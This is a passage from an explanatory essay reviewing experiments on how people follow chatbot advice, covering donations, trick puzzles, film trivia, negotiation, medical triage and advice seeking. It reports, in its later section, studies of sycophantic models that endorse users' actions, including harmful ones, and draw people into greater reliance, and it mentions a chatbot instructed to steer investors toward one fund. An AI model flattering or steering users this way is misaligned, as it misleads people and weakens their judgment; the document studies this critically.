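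Advice that adapts in this way can have a large effect on individuals and none on the average. The average change in donations is

average change = average of [weight of advice × (suggested amount − first plan)]

Suppose one woman plans to give £10 and the chatbot suggests £30, while another plans to give £60 and it suggests £40. If both give the suggestion a weight of 0.5, they donate £20 and £50. Each has changed her donation by £10, but the average is still £35. If the chatbot suggests the amount each already planned, neither changes her donation, however much weight she would have given a different figure.

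Maier and colleagues could have checked for this by measuring how far each of the 92 people to whom the chatbot named an amount moved towards that amount. They instead tested whether larger suggestions went with larger changes in either direction, and found no clear relationship. A suggestion of £50 is close to what someone planning to give £45 had in mind, but far above the plan of someone intending to give £5, so we can't tell much about a suggestion's influence from its size alone.

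Of the three explanations, the chatbot's tendency to agree has the most direct evidence. Behaviour does change when an assistant pushes most people the same way. The assistant in the spending trial usually recommended cutting back. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to promote one fund shifted choices by about 50 percentage points. Advice can also affect moral decisions. Maier and colleagues cite work by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI. This evidence doesn't rule out the explanation that people's values were already settled. A trial could test the two explanations against each other by telling the chatbot to argue for donating a randomly chosen sum. If donations followed that sum, it would suggest people's values were less settled than they looked.

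### Saying one followed advice and being seen to follow it

The donation experiment also helps in interpreting the UK trial. If Maier and colleagues had asked their participants two weeks later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice, most of the 87% whose plans it had endorsed could truthfully have said yes, including those who gave exactly what they had intended from the start. The result might have been close to the UK trial's 75.6%, even though the chatbot had no measurable effect on donations.

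The UK participants may still have changed something because of the advice. They had picked a problem that troubled them and spent 20 minutes on it, which gave the chatbot far more opportunity to suggest something new than a four-minute chat about a lottery prize. But the rate at which people follow advice, even if they report it honestly, doesn't show how often the advice influenced them. The UK trial also found no overall link between how much the chatbot agreed with people and whether they followed its advice, although a closer look suggested that they followed it more when the chatbot flattered them.

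Self-reports can also be wrong in the other direction. This may have happened in the Chinese hospital experiment, where patients with access to a chatbot said they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice than patients without one, but followed it about as often.

Records of behaviour avoid both problems. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their later trades and found that adopting the assistant shifted their investment towards index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points, although the investors chose whether to adopt it. Health and work leave records too, so a future version of the UK trial could offer the conversation to a random half of people with the same problem and then count medical appointments or job applications in both halves. Relationships would be harder to study,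 since nobody keeps a register of difficult conversations between relatives.

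## Wrong answers from an assistant that people may consult or ignore

The donation experiment couldn't show whether people relied on the chatbot when they should have, because a donation to charity has no correct amount. Experimenters can test this with puzzles and quiz questions, which have correct answers, by arranging for a chatbot to get them wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using a chatbot that people were free to ignore. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. It differs from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. It is also broader than automation bias, because the adopted answer may be right.

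### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Participants could ask GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

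In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles without a chatbot and 238 had one available. The second group consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and adopted 93% of the right answers it gave them and 80% of the wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

People adopted about 80% of the wrong answers they received, but this overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because many people make the same mistakes without it. On puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, having it available lowered the share solved by 14 percentage points. People consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles, so if it had no effect on the rest, it lowered the share solved by about 27 points where they did consult it. That means only about 27 of every 100 wrong answers people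 received replaced a correct one. By the same calculation, right answers raised the share solved by about 46 points where people asked for them.

People who expressed more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. The odds of adopting a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust was one standard deviation higher. In the investment and donation experiments, by contrast, stated trust was a poor predictor of how far people followed advice. Trust in an AI's competence may matter more when a question has a right answer. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, and someone who has just copied several answers may report more trust as a result.

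### Questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* with 3,132 participants. Everyone could answer or decline the same six questions about film details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI declined 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined 1% to 6%.

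In one experiment with 843 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table's figures for wrong answers are the total minus the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
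| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, having AI available raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of questions that people declined fell by about 30 points, and the share they answered correctly fell by 17. Under the payment rule, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

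People consulted the AI on 88% of the questions when no money was at stake and 76% when it was. Both rates are well above the rate for the puzzles, probably because people can't work out a fact like the colour of a uniform by thinking harder.

Money also affected what people did with the AI's answers. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on screen whether or not people wanted it, so they couldn't consult it less. Money still doubled the share of correct answers, from 7% to 14%, so people must have rejected the AI's answers more often. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, but if many people had, money should also have improved the scores of people without AI, and it didn't.

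Press reports of these results are broadly accurate. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, is right that accuracy fell to a third when no money was at stake, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments. With money at stake, it fell less, to between half and three-fifths of the level without AI. The confidence figures come from only one of the five experiments. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. With money at stake, it slightly less than doubled, from 37.7 to 73.5. Constantin also reports that the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, the largest drop in any of the experiments.

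The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people about films. They also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

### Confidence among people who follow advice and people who reject it

In the puzzle experiments, access to AI also made people more confident. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, and getting more wrong answers from it didn't measurably lower their rating. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in each answer. People were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

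Advice can also increase people's confidence in their own ability. In a second event-planning experiment, Colombatto and colleagues removed an important step from ChatGPT's plans and showed them to some of 300 participants, chosen at random. Seeing a plan raised these participants' confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but tended to leave out the same step.

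People can become less confident when advice contradicts an estimate they have already made. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below their prediction. Participants were less confident after seeing it, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it.

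So advice can affect a decision even if the person doesn't follow it. Suppose the woman with the pension offer is 80% sure that 100,000 is a fair sum, and will sign if she is at least 70% sure. A chatbot suggests 140,000. She thinks it has misread her scheme and keeps her own figure, which makes the weight of advice 0. But she is now only 60% sure of that figure, so she doesn't sign.

The experiment provides only weak evidence that this happens, because every participant received advice. People might have become less confident from considering the same question twice. The larger fall among those who rejected the advice could also be a statistical artefact. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14% of the confident ones moved towards the advice, compared with 48% of the unconfident ones, so those who rejected it may mostly have started with high ratings. Such ratings would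 tend to fall closer to the average the second time even if the advice had no effect. A comparison group that gave both ratings without seeing advice would show whether the advice caused the fall.

Turning down advice without seeing it seems to have a different effect. In the first event-planning experiment, people who declined ChatGPT's plan became more confident in themselves. They had no conflicting plan to make them doubt their own.

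### A negotiation with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people often ignored an AI that would probably have helped them. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with the same AI model in a different role.

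| Role | What the AI did | Used when making offers | Used when answering offers | Players who preferred it for future games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended a move, which the player could change | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on a move the player had drafted | 43% | 27% | 15% |
| Delegate | Made the move itself, with no veto | 49% | 26% | 19% |

The remaining 21% of players preferred to have no AI. Players bypassed the AI in 45% to 57% of turns when making offers, depending on its role, and in more than 70% when deciding whether to accept an offer.

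Players who asked the adviser for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed the offer they had drafted. The coach may have approved of some drafts, but the difference also fits evidence from judge-advisor experiments that people move less towards advice once they have committed to their own answer.

Only the delegate seemed to improve results. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 54% of the maximum possible gains. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. Once the researchers corrected for testing three roles, even the delegate's effect could be due to chance.

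Zhu and colleagues argue that people undermined the AI's good offers by editing or ignoring them. But editing can't be the main reason the delegate did better than the adviser, because accepted offers made with the AI's help were similar in number and in joint gain (3.2 with the adviser and 3.3 with the delegate). The offers people made on their own differed more, with a joint gain of 2.7 in adviser games and 3.1 in delegate games. The delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly, or the better negotiators may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was handing over control.

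Players had some reason to bypass the AI, since the researchers hadn't told them how well it performed and it took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond. Players who expressed more trust in AI before the first game used the AI more, with a correlation of about 0.25. Using it in the games can't have caused that trust, but trust accounts for only about 6% of the differences in use.

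People consulted the AI about as often in the two experiments, even though one is described as "surrender" and the other as "bypassing". Shaw and Nave's participants bypassed the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, and the negotiators did much the same when making offers. The experiments differed more in what people did after consulting the AI. The puzzle solvers adopted 80% to 93% of the chatbot's answers, while the negotiators sent 71% of the adviser's offers unchanged and often disregarded the coach. People also underused advice in other tasks. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people made less use than they could have of advice from seven artificial advisers, which varied in accuracy and confidence.

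### Surrender or a sensible bet

Following a wrong answer can be reasonable if its source is usually right. Suppose someone has 100 questions about pensions and would get 60 right alone. If a chatbot gets 90 right, copying every answer raises their score to 90. If it gets only 50 right, copying leaves them worse off than working alone. An experimenter who looks only at the chatbot's wrong answers will see the person follow all of them in both cases, although copying is sensible in the first case and a mistake in the second.

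Whether a user should check an answer depends on how much a mistake would cost her. If one answer in ten is wrong and checking takes £1 worth of her time, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than £10. It may therefore be sensible for her to copy a chatbot's answer to a trivia question, but she should check its valuation of her pension.

In the first puzzle experiment, someone who copied the chatbot every time would have got half of the puzzles right, while people working alone solved 46%. So even if participants had known how accurate the chatbot was, most would have had little reason to prefer their own answers. Such puzzles can be checked in a few seconds, for example by adding up the price of the bat and the ball, and this is better evidence of surrender. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible, but they count every wrong answer adopted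 from the chatbot as surrender, even though some people may have thought hard and made the same mistake themselves.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. They got no feedback, and many may have known chatbots as a good source of facts. They stood to win or lose 10 cents on each answer, so it made sense to answer whenever they were more than 50% sure, and people with AI were 73.5% sure on average. At that confidence, even a perfect check would be worth only about 5 cents per question. Their mistake was being so confident in the answers, and the experiment can't show whether their past experience with AI justified that confidence.

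Researchers could distinguish surrender from a sensible bet by letting some people see an AI get 50% of its answers right and others see it get 95% right, then giving both groups the same wrong answers. People making a sensible bet would follow the AI much more often if they had seen the better record, while people who had surrendered would follow it about equally often in both groups.

### What made people reject wrong answers

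Shaw and Nave tested one remedy with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group adopted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% among people without pay or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

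| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

But the harm from wrong answers didn't clearly shrink. People with pay and feedback scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with none, and the others scored about 12 points lower. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between these drops could be due to chance. Pay and feedback also made people better at the puzzles generally, so they had more correct answers to lose. Everyone in the group got both pay and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. In the film experiments, money without feedback also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Almost all the AI's answers there were wrong, however, so those experiments can't show whether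 money would also have made people reject right ones.

More time might mainly help people use good advice. When Shaw and Nave limited people to 30 seconds per puzzle, they adopted 67% of the right answers they received, compared with 80% without a limit. They adopted 72% of the wrong answers with the limit and 75% without it. The difference between the 13-point and 3-point increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a lack of time was the main reason people accepted wrong answers.

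General reminders to check an assistant's answers seem to do little. In the event-planning experiment, a note beside the button for requesting ChatGPT's plan warned that AI can make mistakes and suggested checking important information, but people who used the plan tended to miss the step the researchers had removed. Skitka found much the same with the word "Verify" in the flight simulator. An obstacle meant to keep people from bad advice can also keep them from good advice, as the second button in the experiment by Collins and colleagues seems to have done.

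A warning could be more useful if it appeared only when an answer was likely to be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from an AI, along with a score showing the AI's confidence. Accuracy rose by 20% when the score matched how often the AI was right. People tended to accept wrong answers shown with high confidence and to reject right answers shown with too little. A confidence score would therefore have helped with the film questions only if it had been low for the uniform colours and hairstyles that the model made up.

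## Medical symptoms: from the assistant's knowledge to the user's choice

In the puzzle and film experiments, the question was already written down, so the chatbot had all the information it needed. A woman with a pain in her side has to describe it first, and she may not know which details matter. If the reply mentions several possible causes, she has to decide which to take seriously. Even if she consults a chatbot and is willing to follow its advice, she may still get little benefit from its medical knowledge.

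*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an assistant's medical knowledge is lost before the user makes a choice. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

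The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

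| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | over 40% | about 43% |

The figure of over 40% comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

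The models' lead over their users is partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models were also much worse at deciding where to seek care than at naming conditions. If people had always copied the models' choices about where to seek care, the share of right decisions would have risen only from about 43% to 56%.

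### Where the advice got lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models, compared with 95% when the models read the whole scenario. At most 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition. So at least about half of the people who received a relevant suggestion left it out of their answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user with symptoms of gallstones left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

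The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, they first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the person gave more details. In two others, they focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Some people narrowed the conversation by asking questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

Even when a model's reply included the right condition, people found it hard to recognise. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

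A few words can make a large difference, as a scenario described by the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre shows. A young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. His neck is stiff and light hurts his eyes. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs emergency care.

One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from the light. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o replied that it might be a migraine or tension headache, and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. It didn't ask how the headache had started. Another participant, given the same scenario, wrote that they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call for help.

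The first participant knew from the scenario that the headache was sudden but didn't say so. That omission may not fully explain why the replies differed, since the second message also asked directly what to do. But after the first reply, more trust in GPT-4o could only have made things worse, because someone who had meant to go to hospital would have stayed at home if they followed the advice.

### Why a small effect need not mean low trust

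Everyone in the three chatbot groups had to use the model at least once, so the consultation rate was 100%. What happened next had two stages:

share of answers that the chatbot makes right = consultation rate × chance that the right suggestion appears × chance that the person keeps it

With the trial's figures, this is about 1 × 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.34. The calculation is rough because some people may have thought of the right condition without the chatbot's help.

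Two people can be right equally often for different reasons. Suppose one describes symptoms so poorly that the chatbot makes the right suggestion only 35% of the time, but always accepts it when it appears. Another describes symptoms fully, gets the right suggestion 95% of the time, and accepts it 37% of the time. Both are right in about 35% of cases, though the first relies on the chatbot far more. Weight of advice can't distinguish them either, because the measure assumes that the person received a single piece of advice and understood it.

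In this trial, someone who trusted the model completely and always copied one of its suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, about as often as the actual participants were. In a survey afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming relevant conditions.

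Distrust may still be part of the explanation. One participant apparently withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions were right. If many people do this, distrust lowers both the quality of the advice and the chance that they follow it.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, so a good part of the loss comes from how people describe symptoms and choose between suggestions. But they still fell well short of the 95% the models achieved alone, which suggests that some information gets lost in any conversation.

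### When the advice arrives intact

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the first of these problems. In March 2024, they showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw an answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

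The table gives the number of people who chose correctly, worked out from the published percentages.

| What the case needed | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| A doctor, but not urgently | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 |
| Self-care | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 |
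| All cases | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 |

Overall accuracy rose from 53% to 64% with Ada and didn't change with ChatGPT. But after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 people chose more urgent care than before and 11 chose less urgent care. Five more people recognised an emergency and ten fewer recognised a case for self-care, and these changes almost cancelled out.

A score that counts every error equally also doesn't show how serious each error is. Recognising five more emergencies might well justify ten unnecessary appointments. But with only 22 emergencies in each group, the improvement could be due to chance.

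The other 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their first choice, many perhaps because the reply agreed with it. The trial can't show how well people distinguished good advice from bad, because its counts of who switched are inconsistent. For example, 170 people in the Ada group supposedly started with a wrong answer and got correct advice, but only 141 in that group started with a wrong answer.

### Newer models and assistants that ask questions

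The models in the Oxford trial are now old, and OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o that participants used. But medical knowledge wasn't the main problem, at least for naming conditions. The models were weaker at judging what level of care people needed, and newer models haven't clearly overcome this. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time. Newer models did no better overall, although models that reason before answering had improved at recognising cases for self-care.

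ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, also performed poorly. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that when the case described family or friends playing down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. A user who mentions that her husband thinks it's nothing may therefore hear his opinion repeated as the chatbot's own advice. OpenAI said that the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

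Assistants that interview the user address the loss of information more directly. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a Google assistant, to which they described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions or continued the conversation for several turns before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version. A list counted as accurate if any of its first five diagnoses matched what a clinician had told the user.

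The model did about as well choosing its own questions as it did with the standard ones that doctors learn. But only 1,228 users reported a clinician's diagnosis, so the accuracy figures don't cover people who recovered at home. The researchers scored the assistant's list, not what users believed or did after reading it.

People also like assistants to ask them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants rated an assistant that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than one that didn't. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for an appointment, and offered them to 5,960 US adults. People who used the guided versions were more likely to feel ready for the visit and confident about what to ask. Independent clinicians also rated those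 conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. Neither study's ratings show whether people went on to make better decisions.

So the gap has probably narrowed at the first stage, where the assistant has to find out what is wrong. OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the one in the Oxford trial. It is much less clear whether users have become better at recognising the right advice. A registered trial listed by Syfrah could help answer this, because it records people's first guesses before they use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and compares their results with those of the model working alone.

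### Whether people put off seeing a doctor

Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had recently used AI for health, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. Far more had used it to do research before a visit (59%) or after one (56%).

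The 14% counts only people who skipped care. A chatbot may also frighten someone into making an appointment, and the net effect on visits depends on both groups. In the German trial, 4% of participants chose less urgent care after reading ChatGPT's answer and 13% chose more urgent care. A question about skipped care alone would have picked up at most the 4% and missed the 13%.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest why advice can lead people to see a doctor. Some felt overwhelmed by a list of very different possible causes, or confused when it contradicted their own view, and decided to let a doctor sort it out. Ada's advice more often led people to choose less urgent care (16%) than more urgent care (11%). In the Oxford trial, people using a chatbot judged the scenarios to be about as urgent as the control group did, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

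These experiments recorded what people said they would do about somebody else's symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on actual patients, who became less uncertain and used care more appropriately after consulting an AI symptom checker. The results for Ada and ChatGPT suggest that a dedicated symptom checker may affect people differently from a general chatbot.

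In the Chinese hospital experiment, patients with access to a chatbot were about as likely to keep their appointments as those without it. But patients got access only after booking, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who ask a chatbot first and never book. Chen and colleagues also found that patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks. This estimate was only marginally significant, and those who didn't return may have recovered, gone elsewhere or decided to wait.

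Some people skip a medical visit because of a chatbot without strongly trusting it. In the American survey, 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, while 14% had skipped a visit, so at least seven in ten of those who skipped one lacked strong trust. Some may have had few alternatives. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

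## How one consultation changes the next

A chatbot's answer can affect a person's later decisions by changing how often they consult it and how much weight they give its advice. If the woman with the pension offer likes what she reads, she may ask again next month about her savings and give that answer more weight. If she catches a mistake, she may not ask again, or may give the next answer less weight.

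When people's consultation rates and the weight they give a chatbot's advice change together, its average influence can grow even if the average rate and average weight stay the same. Suppose everyone in a group consults it 50% of the time and gives its advice a weight of 0.4. Its average influence, the rate multiplied by the weight, is 0.20. A year later, half the group has had good experiences and consults it 80% of the time with a weight of 0.6. The other half has been disappointed and consults it 20% of the time with a weight of 0.2. The average rate is still 50% and the average weight is still 0.4, but the average influence has risen to 0.26.

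### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with users too readily or to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no side.

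On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The article's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

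Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those with the flattering model rated how right they were about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to make amends, for instance by apologising, was half a point (10%) lower. Two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined conflicts found larger effects. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

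Weight of advice does not capture the effect of advice that only confirms a person's first opinion. If an assistant agrees with a man who walked out of his brother's wedding, he may become surer that he was right and less likely to apologise.

Flattery also made people think better of the model. They rated its competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and their average rating of how likely they were to return with similar questions was 13% higher. They gave that rating straight after one exchange, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone came back.

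In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted the reply more and were more willing to return to its author, but flattery changed their view of the conflict about as much as it did for those who thought an AI wrote it. As in the investment experiments, people who trusted an AI less than a human were not less open to its influence.

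Because the comparison model in these experiments disapproved of what the user had done, some of the difference in willingness to return may come from people avoiding a critic. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without taking sides. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about matters such as ending a friendship.

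Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. People with the flattering chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. Flattery therefore made people expect to consult the chatbot more and rely on it more. The smaller gap appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a single shift than an effect that kept building, although people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks.

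This trial couldn't measure voluntary return either, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid a $10 bonus for completing them all. About 16% of participants with a chatbot dropped out, with no clear difference between the three versions. People whose chatbot kept challenging them were apparently no more likely to leave, though the bonus gave them a reason to stay.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to observing a choice in an experiment with 500 people, who talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

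A flattering answer may also make people less likely to consult someone else. In another experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to a flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough. They also expected it to take more effort to get a friend or relative to understand it. Both effects were small, and in the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one.

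### What people infer from a mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would judge a person's. Someone who fails at an easy task probably isn't very able, while failing at a hard one reveals much less. But tasks that are easy for people aren't always easy for an AI, so the same inference can be wrong about a chatbot.

Suppose the woman with the pension offer thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is competent. She assumes that a competent adviser would miscount the years between two dates 1% of the time, and an incompetent one 20% of the time. If the chatbot miscounts, she should lower the chance that it is competent to 1 in 21, or about 5%. For a hard question, such as how to value a pension that rises with inflation, she assumes that a competent adviser would be wrong 40% of the time and an incompetent one 70% of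 the time. A mistake on that question should lower the chance only to about 36%.

These conclusions would be reasonable if the chatbot were a person. But suppose that competent chatbots get 10% of questions wrong, whether people find them easy or hard, and incompetent ones get 30% wrong. After either mistake, she should then put the chance that the chatbot is competent at 25%. She would overreact to the miscounted years and underreact to the faulty valuation, which could cost her far more.

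Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with school maths problems and an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success on a problem had no relation to how hard people found it, but the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children on the website ParentData.org. They showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations, in which the chatbot gave three useful answers and then two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings. For the other half, the answers were equally useless but further from what the user wanted. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example,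 advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

| | Saw reasonable mistakes | Saw unreasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger among parents who saw the unreasonable mistakes. All these parents saw errors, and only the kind of error varied, unlike in the study where people abandoned a statistical model after watching it err. The parents were also watching other people's conversations, and a useless answer to one's own question might reduce trust more.

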